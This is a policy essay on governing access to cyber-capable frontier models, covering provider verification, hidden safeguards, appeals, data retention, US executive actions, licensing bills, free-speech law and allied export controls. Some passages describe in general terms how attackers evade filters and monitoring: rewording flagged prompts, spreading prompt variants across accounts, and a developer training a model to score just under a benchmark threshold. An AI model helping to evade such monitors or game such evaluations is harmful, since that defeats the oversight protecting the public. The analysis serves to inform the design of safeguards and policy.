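People can't tell whether a provider has treated them fairly if they don't know its criteria. Anthropic publishes the factors it considers for its Cyber Verification Program, including the kind of work, whether it can confirm who the applicant is, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A dishonest applicant can tailor an application to these factors. A provider can limit this risk by publishing what evidence it wants, checking that evidence independently and keeping secret how it detects misuse.

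Users also need to know when a safeguard has affected an answer. In June 2026, AI researchers and developers complained about hidden limits in Fable 5, which users could not detect when they hit them (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic defended the hidden limits in a passage quoted by Willison, saying that people can probe visible safeguards, so those have to be more robust and take longer to build. It nevertheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the switch to a weaker model visible.

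The company was right about the security risk, because an attacker who knows exactly which phrase triggered a filter can rewrite it. But a provider can name the general category instead, such as "offensive cybersecurity". Even this helps an honest user, because Fable's filters also check files and search results, so the user may not have typed the text that triggered them.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme shows why people need a way to appeal. In August, OpenAI admitted that it had removed access from some individual accounts because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked the users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. According to its help page at the time, verification did not support "retries or appeals". By November, OpenAI allowed some applicants another attempt, but its support staff still could not override a denial or explain the checks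 behind it.

Providers can decide applications quickly. Anthropic aims to answer them within seven business days, and AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and the verification programme approved that afternoon. Appeals should also have a deadline, and someone other than the first reviewer should decide them. If one in ten of the 5,000 wrongly flagged users appealed and each case took half an hour, the provider would need about 250 hours of staff time.

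Attackers will appeal as well, and a tight deadline may push reviewers to approve doubtful cases. A missed deadline should therefore send the case to a more senior reviewer, while the user keeps the fallback model. Opening the dangerous function automatically would reward anyone who could flood the provider with appeals. (Companies can run such appeals themselves, but users who object to a government order may need a court.)

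### Verification without a large employer

Identity checks can exclude people who have done nothing suspicious. Anthropic's checks reject digital IDs, student cards, employee badges and temporary paper IDs. A refugee without a passport could fail, as could someone waiting for a replacement driving licence. Daybreak requires individuals to have a paid plan and a hardware key, which are minor expenses for a company but not for a student in a poor country. It is also unavailable in some regions, regardless of the applicant's occupation.

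People without an institution have fewer ways to get access. Anthropic accepts individuals only at the lowest tier of its cyber programme, and they must have a paid plan. A user of Cursor, a coding tool that runs Claude, learned in the support thread *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program* that only enterprise teams could join through Cursor. Anthropic's free plan for scientists requires a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution, but any researcher may apply for its project credits.

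The checks also create sensitive records. Anthropic uses a company called Persona, which collects a government ID and a selfie. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* explains that the system turns the selfie into a template of the user's face. If the images leaked, users could not change their faces as they could a password. The chat service Discord had dropped Persona after its users objected. Anthropic says Persona holds the images and may use them only for verification and preventing fraud, but ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the help page gives no specific period for keeping them.

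Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme with the checks banks run on customers, which look for departures from a normal pattern. The weakness of this method is that testing a client's defences looks abnormal next to almost any other customer's work.

Providers could accept other evidence from people who work alone, such as a history of reporting flaws responsibly, control of a software project's code, or a reference from an established maintainer. References are easier to fake than a company's registration, and nobody supervises an independent researcher. To compensate, a provider could start with lower usage limits and closer monitoring, then relax both as the researcher builds a record.

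### Privacy and monitoring

Monitoring protects low-risk users indirectly, because a provider that can catch attackers later doesn't have to block as many doubtful requests in advance. But monitoring requires the provider to keep users' conversations, some of which are confidential.

Before June 2026, many business customers used Claude with zero data retention, meaning the provider stored neither their prompts nor the answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it didn't offer this arrangement for them and kept all their traffic for 30 days, even when customers reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumer plans didn't change, since the company already kept those conversations.

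Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies keeping data on the grounds that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. If these are spread over 30 accounts and ten days, each may look harmless, and a system that deletes every request after answering it can't connect them. This is a good argument for keeping data for some time, but it doesn't explain why the company needs 30 days rather than seven.

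Under the policy, Anthropic promises not to train models on the data. Employees can't read it by default, and a small group of reviewers may do so only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. Each time they look, it is recorded in a log that they can't alter.

Critics focused on the exceptions. In a forum thread started by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one commenter objected that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases", and added that a coding agent may send the company practically the whole codebase. Anthropic keeps flagged content for longer than 30 days, which could affect many harmless users. If a provider kept the conversations of all 5,095 people flagged by the imaginary screen, about 5,000 of those people would be harmless. A fair rule would require the provider to delete the material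 soon after a reviewer cleared the user.

Stored conversations are also a security risk, since a thief who broke into the archive would find source code and business plans from thousands of companies. Banks, hospitals and law firms often could not accept the retention rule. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

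On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The conversations stay on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across them that indicate a problem and reports its type and severity to OpenAI, whose staff never see the text. By November, customers with zero data retention had to set this up before they could use GPT-6 Cyber.

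Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and warnings go to their own security teams, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists a 30-day minimum retention period for everyone else, including for Fable 5.2.

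Each design gives up some security. Anthropic's design works well when a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the employer wants to catch the thief. It works badly when the customer is the attacker, because the warning then goes to the attacker. Filters still check individual requests, but a patient attacker can design a campaign to get past them. Anthropic therefore has to choose eligible customers carefully.

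OpenAI receives its own alerts, so it can act against a dishonest customer, but nobody at the company can read the conversation to check whether an alert is a mistake. If its alerts were as imprecise as the hypothetical screen, most of the customers it punished on an alert alone would be innocent. Innocent customers can clear themselves by sharing the conversation with OpenAI, but they have to give up their privacy to do so.

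At least for large organisations with security teams, these arrangements are still better than a 30-day archive that the provider can open, but they do little for a person with an ordinary subscription. OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. An independent security researcher who joins Anthropic's cyber programme normally has to accept data retention, while a large bank may get an exemption. For individuals, the realistic protections are a shorter storage period, a narrow rule about who may read the data, and prompt deletion after a false alarm.

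### An expiry date

Open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by about half a year, so a restriction that made sense in June may be pointless by December. It still burdens legitimate users until someone removes it. When Anthropic launched Fable with a broad biology filter, it hoped to narrow the filter soon but set no date. A large improvement came about two months later, but professional biologists were still waiting for access to Fable in November.

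A provider could let each block on a cyber function expire after six months unless it publishes a reason to renew it, such as a test showing that open models still can't do the same thing. However, attackers could plan around the expiry date, and a careless provider might let a block lapse while it was still needed. For functions that could help someone kill many people, the expiry date should therefore trigger a review, and the block should stay in place unless the provider decides to lift it.

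Flags on individual accounts should expire too. If nobody has confirmed a suspicion after 90 days, the provider could remove the flag and restore normal service. Otherwise, thousands of harmless people could stay under suspicion for as long as they use the model. An attacker might wait out the 90 days, but the provider would keep screening the account.

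## Who should decide, and under what rules?

Until 2026, the company that built a model nearly always decided whether to restrict access to it and whether to renew a restriction that had an expiry date. Since June, officials in the US executive branch have made some of these decisions too. Several proposals in Congress would give the power to a regulator acting under a statute, as European Union law already does.

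### Company, White House or regulator

The developer knows the model best, because it has the pre-release test results and can see how customers use the hosted version. Its engineers can also repair the safeguards. But it knows much less about foreign intelligence services' plans, and it can't test a competitor's unreleased model. A developer loses sales if it withholds a model and its customers' trust if someone misuses it, but strangers suffer most of the damage from an attack. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating, nobody outside the company had to agree. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argues that Congress already made the mistake of leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

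A developer can shut off an account or a whole model within minutes. A customer who objects can complain to the company, sue if it broke a contract, or switch to a competitor. Switching is often the most useful option, because another company may sell something similar within weeks.

Officials can read classified intelligence about who is trying to obtain a model and compare models from several companies. But they depend on those companies for access and often for technical explanations. They also have a reason to restrict too much, because people are likely to blame them for an attack that follows a warning, while few will ever hear about the flaws a software company failed to find because it was denied access. Officials may also want to favour allies and punish critics.

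The executive can act almost as fast as a company. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, for example, took effect at once. But the executive's decisions are the hardest to challenge. Companies have little power to contest export controls in court, and if officials merely ask a company to hold a model back, a court may have no formal decision to review.

A statutory regulator would have to apply criteria Congress had written, give its reasons and defend them in court. It would take longest to set up, but could then move quickly if the law gave it emergency powers. How much it knew would depend on its budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one proposed framework, warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the testers' capacity.

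Suppose companies finish 20 frontier models a year and the agency can test 15. If every model needs approval, the backlog grows by five models a year. If companies may release models unless the agency objects, five models a year reach the public untested. The Institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, government could test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

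### What Executive Order 14409 says

The June order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for new models' hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

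The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can use it to ask whether a model it is still developing counts as covered. The company can also let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. A company that planned to give its partners a model on 1 October could give the government access from the start of September. The order doesn't limit the time between the partner release and the public release.

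Early access is meant to protect critical infrastructure. Another part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Several of these groups had complained about being left out of Project Glasswing in April. But the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered.

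The NSA is an understandable choice because it has more hacking expertise than almost any other part of the government. But it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting sensitive American ones, so it could use its month of early access to warn American software makers about unknown flaws the model finds, or to collect those flaws and exploit them. The order calls for rules on use, confidentiality and nondisclosure, but leaves their content to the framework.

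The order also contains a reassurance for companies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The reassurance is limited because it covers only that section, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department didn't technically break the promise when it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later, because it used export-control law.

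The order gives companies no new legal protection, since it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue on the basis of the order, and neither can a security company that the government leaves off a list of partners.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes weaknesses in a voluntary review system. Such a system can miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also gathers sensitive details about the strongest models on government computers, which makes those computers attractive to attackers.

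### GPT-5.6 and the choice of users

The White House was already influencing who could use frontier models before the order. In the spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, it was worried about national security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both existing users and the government. The second worry has more to do with the government's own access as a large customer than with preventing misuse.

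On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It had planned to launch the model openly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could.

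It isn't clear how much say officials had over individual partners. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government, which leaves open whether officials could reject any of them, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as vetted by the government. The officials' role was clear with Mythos 5, because the Commerce Secretary's exemption listed the organisations that could use the model.

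On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The delay had lasted 12 days, which is short compared with the roughly six months that open-weight models take to catch up. The delay may have been useful if government testers or the partners found something in that time, but neither OpenAI nor the government has shown what they learned.

### The unpublished framework

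The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official saying it was finished on time. The White House would not describe the framework's contents or say who had seen it. Staff discussed it with companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only those taking part would learn the details.

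The framework would exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. If those models are well behind the frontier, the exemption adds little risk, because attackers can already download equivalents. But price and openness are poor substitutes for measuring what a model can do. A cheap open model that could attack hardened networks would be more worrying than an expensive closed one with the same skill, because nobody could withdraw the open model after its release.

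The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By early December there was still no report of its publication.

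A secret review framework favours the companies that have seen it. A large developer that has read the framework can plan its tests and launch date around it, while a start-up that hasn't must guess whether its next model will be covered. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

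The public also had less information about the tests. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI still published its evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July.

### The charge of licensing without law

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, writes that the US administration now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Congress did not explicitly authorise any of this. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks the steps together do.

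Whether Conner is right depends on what would happen to a company that refused. His evidence is that Anthropic lost both of its newest models in June after a dispute with officials, and that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. He infers that OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate. It sells to the government, and it had previously restricted access to strong cyber models.

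No company is publicly known to have refused a request under the framework, so nobody knows what the penalty would be. That uncertainty may be enough to make a company comply, even if it thinks an order to shut its model down is unlikely, because a few weeks' delay would cost much less than a shutdown. If a shutdown would cost 20 times as much as the delay, complying is cheaper on average whenever refusal carries more than a 5% chance of a shutdown.

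Conner also worries about favouritism. Officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, or delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and Conner has no evidence that either has happened. They are still a good test of the rules, because nothing the government has published would reveal such a decision or give the losing side a way to reverse it.

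He writes that the action against Anthropic may even have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose any such restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it.

Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute to create a mandatory licensing system, and that the courts would have quickly stopped one created by executive order alone. The informal system avoids this problem because when a company agrees to a request, a court has very little to strike down.

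### The case for secrecy and speed

There are reasonable arguments on the government's side. If a cyber benchmark contains real, unfixed flaws, publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Attackers would also learn from a detailed threshold which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking. A developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold without making it safer.

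These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, and perhaps the exact passing score. They don't apply to most of what a framework would contain, such as how long a review lasts, how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, and whom a company can ask to reconsider. OpenAI publishes a description of its Critical level, which seems unlikely to have helped any hacker. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the framework to be secret. Attackers can also learn a good deal from the outcome, because a limited release at the government's request shows them which model officials are worried about.

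The argument about speed is stronger. AI models' hacking ability improved so much between April and December 2026 that a law drafted in the spring might have targeted the wrong models by the time it passed. Congress can draft quickly, and *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how the FRONTIER Act was introduced in July, seven weeks after a discussion draft. But by December Congress had passed none of the main frontier AI bills. Meanwhile the executive kept adding requirements, and a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

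Urgency justifies letting officials act before anyone has reviewed their reasons. It doesn't explain why nobody should review them a month later.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act separates the power to investigate a model from the power to restrict it. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline.

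Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states. The Office can do so to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through the provider's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

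The Commission's power to block a model comes from Article 93, not from either of these articles. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A provider that refuses access or ignores a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine, and a provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts.

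The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, the day after the deadline for the unpublished American framework. Its powers and the conditions for using them are public, but its procedure is likely to be slower than an American export-control letter, and it still has a lot of discretion over what counts as a systemic risk. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, governments that regulate frontier AI are beginning to agree that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The American government keeps its own framework secret.

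### The American proposals

By early December 2026, three serious proposals were before Congress, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. None of these proposals is law.

| Proposal | Who can stop a release | What would justify it | Who tests the model |
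|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce Department | Danger, without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | The model has not met the conditions for approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce Secretary | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | Government evaluators inside the company |
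| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | A catastrophic risk | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |

MONITOR is a true licensing law. If the regulator does nothing, the model stays off the market, so the developer bears the losses from every delay. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which supports Conner's description of the current system. Licensing makes sense if one bad release could cause a disaster, but it lets an understaffed agency hold up every model just by being slow.

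The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the original FRONTIER Act, from July, let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment. The revised version is the least prescriptive of the three, which leaves companies more freedom over how they make models safe. But without binding standards, a company might not know in advance what would get its model blocked.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most direct knowledge of models, because government evaluators would test them before companies used them internally or released them. The Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures, including most of the standards meant to guide that power, would not start for 18 months.

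If the Commerce Department blocked a model under one of these laws, the company could normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress decided otherwise. A judge would ask whether the department had followed the law and had a reasonable basis for its decision, and would usually respect its technical judgement. The model would stay blocked in the meantime unless the judge suspended the order.

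Under Anthropic's draft, the department would instead have to petition a court first and present its own detailed case that the model is dangerous. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

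Calvin's objection is good, because a judge who weighs only one side's losses will block too little. Judges also have little experience of cyber evaluations, and they would have to decide without relying on the people who do. But Anthropic's wariness is understandable after the 90 minutes' notice it says it got in June, and a hearing would have forced officials to produce written evidence. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

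Under the SAFE AI Act's emergency power, the Commerce Secretary could still have halted Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June, and Anthropic would have had to persuade a judge that the danger was exaggerated. Under Anthropic's draft, Fable would have stayed online while officials explained to a judge why a bypass was catastrophic when, according to the company, weaker public models could produce the same results. On the public evidence, the officials would probably have lost. If they had been right about a serious threat from a foreign intelligence service, the delay could have been very harmful.

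### Does the First Amendment protect access to a model?

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried and failed to stop the New York Times from publishing secret documents about the Vietnam War. The standard associated with the case allows a ban only if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

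In 1979, the US government won a temporary order stopping a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, and no higher court ever ruled on whether the order was lawful.

Whether any of this applies to AI depends first on whether a model involves speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider training algorithms and model weights separately. Training algorithms probably have some protection because engineers write them in a form that other people read and discuss, but weights probably don't because they are instructions to a machine. In a 1990s case about exporting encryption software, an appeals court drew a similar line between source code, which programmers read, and object code. The court's opinion is not binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

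A model's answers are the most likely to have free-speech protection, because people use them to express their own ideas and have a right to receive information. So a developer that wants to publish a model's weights may have a weaker claim than a customer who wants to keep using a chatbot.

Mark and Scher think a rule that requires approval before a company releases a model or offers access to it would count as an administrative prior restraint, the kind a licensing system creates. Courts allow these restraints if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify each refusal. These safeguards may be unnecessary if the rule applies regardless of what the speech is about. Mark and Scher support restricting dangerous models, so they have a reason to prefer this reading, but they also set out the arguments against it.

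Courts have often let the government regulate software because of what it does. One court upheld the indictment of an engineer for illegally exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors, even though he argued that code is speech. Courts could uphold a rule against helping people break into computers on similar grounds.

A rule that targets particular subjects, such as instructions for biological weapons, has to pass a harder test: it must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Mark and Scher believe the government could often meet that test, and cite a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training terrorist groups in law without proof that an attack was imminent. A ban on a whole model would be much harder to defend because it would also stop people from using the model to write a novel or summarise a court judgment.

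If the unpublished framework were mandatory, it would do badly on the four safeguards. Its threshold is classified, the order doesn't limit how long the public may have to wait, companies can't enforce anything in court, and the order doesn't require officials to justify a request. But the framework is voluntary, so a company challenging it would first have to show that the government had forced it to comply. The Supreme Court accepted such an argument in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), when it ruled against a state commission that had pressured distributors to stop selling certain books by sending them notices that mentioned possible prosecution. An AI company would need evidence of a comparable threat, and a request from the White House might not be enough.

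A statute could meet these conditions and still let officials act quickly. For example, Congress could allow the Commerce Department to halt a model at once on a published ground, but make the order lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Federal courts already use the same limit for emergency orders they grant without hearing the other party. The judge reviewing the halt could examine classified evidence in private and would have to weigh the harm on both sides. Under such a law, officials could have halted Fable 5 on 12 June, but by 26 June they would have had to give a judge their evidence about China or let the model come back.

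## Can partner countries run compatible controls?

If an American judge upheld an order against Fable 5, the order would bind Anthropic but not a company in Paris or Tokyo. If that company sold an equally capable model without a comparable restriction, attackers could buy from it instead. They could also reach the American model through a partner country, for example by using a reseller in Singapore or a poorly secured account at a London bank.

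In the invented population, blocking exploit-writing, with exemptions for verified professionals, stops 88 of 100 attackers. Suppose half of those 88 then try an equivalent model in a partner country. If the partner's controls stop 40% of them, about 26 get through, and the two countries together stop 62 attackers instead of 88. If the partner's controls stop 85%, about seven get through.

Compatible controls need to have equal effect, but they can rest on different laws and wording. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in restricting sales of chip-making machines to China, as Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* recounts. The American rules named China, while Japan required a licence to export 23 kinds of equipment to most of the world and named no target. Under both sets of rules, a Chinese buyer could not get an advanced machine without government permission.

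Partner countries can add little control over the models themselves, because American companies host most of the strongest ones and Washington can give those companies orders directly. Partners can help more with checking customers, because a provider in San Francisco sees only an account, while the authorities in the customer's country hold the company register and can prosecute a dishonest reseller. The more serious limit is that no arrangement among allies can stop a Chinese company from publishing an equivalent open-weight model half a year later.

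Chicago Policy Review proposes that allies who get the most capable models should commit to common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on end users and limits on passing access to others. Partners would also need a shared definition of what they are controlling, legal power over remote use, and enforcement staff. None of the four jurisdictions below has all of this.

| Requirement | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Japan |
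|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Classified cyber benchmark | Models with "systemic risk", defined for safety rules | None in law | None in law |
| Power over remote use | Disputed | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Who counts as foreign | Depends on citizenship or permanent residence | Depends mainly on where the recipient is | Depends mainly on where the recipient is | Depends on residence and foreign influence |
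| Misuse reports from developers | Mostly voluntary | Compulsory for serious incidents | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Enforcement | Commerce Department, with CAISI for testing | National export authorities, plus the AI Office | Export and customs authorities, with AISI for testing | Economy ministry, with a small AI safety institute |
| Re-supply | Rules follow the item abroad | Mainly licence conditions | Mainly licence conditions | Mainly licence conditions |

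### No shared definition

The Centre for Future Generations found no international agreement on whether advanced AI is a dual-use technology. The main list of dual-use goods comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate their export controls. The list covers some software, but neither it nor the EU's version names general-purpose AI models. Both also exempt software that is "generally available to the public", which could be read to include a chatbot that anyone with a credit card can use. The American rules have a similar exception for widely distributed software, and according to the Harvard Law Review, it would have given Anthropic a plausible defence in June.

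The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The American benchmark for covered frontier models measures hacking ability. A large model that was poor at hacking could therefore fall only in the European category, and a small model that was very good at it only in the American one, unless the European Commission designated the small model individually.

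Partners can't copy the American threshold while it is secret. The US government could share the benchmark with partner officials with security clearance. That would be fairly easy with Britain, whose intelligence services already work closely with the NSA, but harder with the EU, which has 27 member governments. Publishing a description of the capability, without the test questions, would help all partners at once.

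### Is using a hosted model an export?

The lawsuit over the June order ended without a ruling on whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model is an export. The closest thing to an official American answer is three opinions on cloud computing from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. In 2009, BIS said that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of data that a customer produces with it and sends abroad. In 2011, it added that such a company doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. In the 2014 opinion, which is closest to the case of a chatbot, BIS said that software isn't exported when customers use it in the cloud without downloading it. These opinions answered particular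 companies' questions, so they don't settle every case, but software companies built a large international business on the 2014 opinion.

BIS also wrote in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the technology behind it. Yet Reddie reports that when the government relaxed its order against Anthropic in June 2026, it said approved organisations would no longer need a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5. Those terms describe moving goods, but the model had stayed on its provider's computers.

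The House of Representatives tried to fill this gap in January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of an item under American jurisdiction if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security. Its sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. IAPS's paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that such rentals could increase China's access to computing power by at least 60% in 2026. IAPS expects that the bill could also affect how BIS treats remote use of AI models.

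The Senate version is narrower. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, it covers cloud infrastructure (rented computing) and users connected to a list of countries that includes China. It probably would not cover an ordinary chatbot subscription. The American law that partners would have to match would be very different depending on which version passed.

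BIS has since restricted rented computing without calling it an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for a significant amount is a total processing score of 12 million, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Because the rule controls chips, it does little to stop someone from asking a hosted model for an exploit.

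EU law defines exports to include making controlled software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU, and British law is similar. These definitions clearly cover downloading a model, but they probably don't cover prompting one remotely, since the user never receives it. Japan controls transactions that provide listed technology to people abroad or to non-residents. This wording may fit remote services better, but general-purpose models aren't on the list.

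Rozenshtein points out that a single answer might itself be controlled. This applies in all four jurisdictions, because each controls some technology for developing hacking software under a Wassenaar rule described below. But it is unclear who the exporter would be, because under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion it could be the user who asked.

Sanctions are an alternative when the target is a hostile state. Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and since December 2023 the EU has banned the supply of certain business and industrial-design software to Russian companies. But sanctions need a named country, organisation or person, so they can't do much about a criminal whom nobody has identified.

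### What a provider may ask a European user

A control that depends on who the user is requires someone to check, and the United States and Japan use different criteria. The American deemed-export rule is based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Japan's rule depends on whether someone is a resident and, since 2022, also on whether a foreign government has strong influence over them. A Chinese engineer who has lived in Osaka for ten years could therefore count as foreign under the American rule but not the Japanese one. A Japanese engineer paid by a foreign government could be restricted in Japan.

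European data-protection law limits how a provider can check who its users are. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect no more personal data than it needs and to have a legal ground for collecting it. A legal obligation is a valid ground only if it comes from EU law or a member state's law. An American company that asks every user in Europe for a passport because the US government requires it would therefore need another ground. It could, for example, cite its own legitimate interests, but it would have to show that these outweigh the users' interests.

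The template that a verification company makes from a selfie is harder to justify, because the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify a person. The provider would usually need explicit consent, which may not count as freely given if refusing means losing the service. Offering another way to pass the check, such as a video call or a national electronic ID, would help make the consent valid. Under the GDPR, a foreign authority's demand for personal data is also not in itself enough to make a transfer lawful, so the company could not send American officials a list of a model's Polish users just because they asked for it.

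The EU also restricts discrimination between its own citizens. Its 2018 geo-blocking regulation generally bars companies that sell online services in the EU from turning customers away because of their nationality or place of residence within it. There is an exception where EU law, or a member state's law that complies with it, forbids the sale, but an American order doesn't qualify. A provider that kept French customers and dropped Romanian ones to comply with a US Commerce Department order could therefore break EU law.

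These rules don't prevent a compatible European control. If the EU passed its own law requiring checks before someone could use an exploit-writing function, providers would have their legal obligation, and the exception on geo-blocking would apply. The law would still have to be proportionate, but it could distinguish between Europeans and some foreigners, as EU sanctions do when they stop banks from taking large deposits from many Russian citizens. Under these rules, though, Washington can't get European compatibility just by giving orders to American companies.

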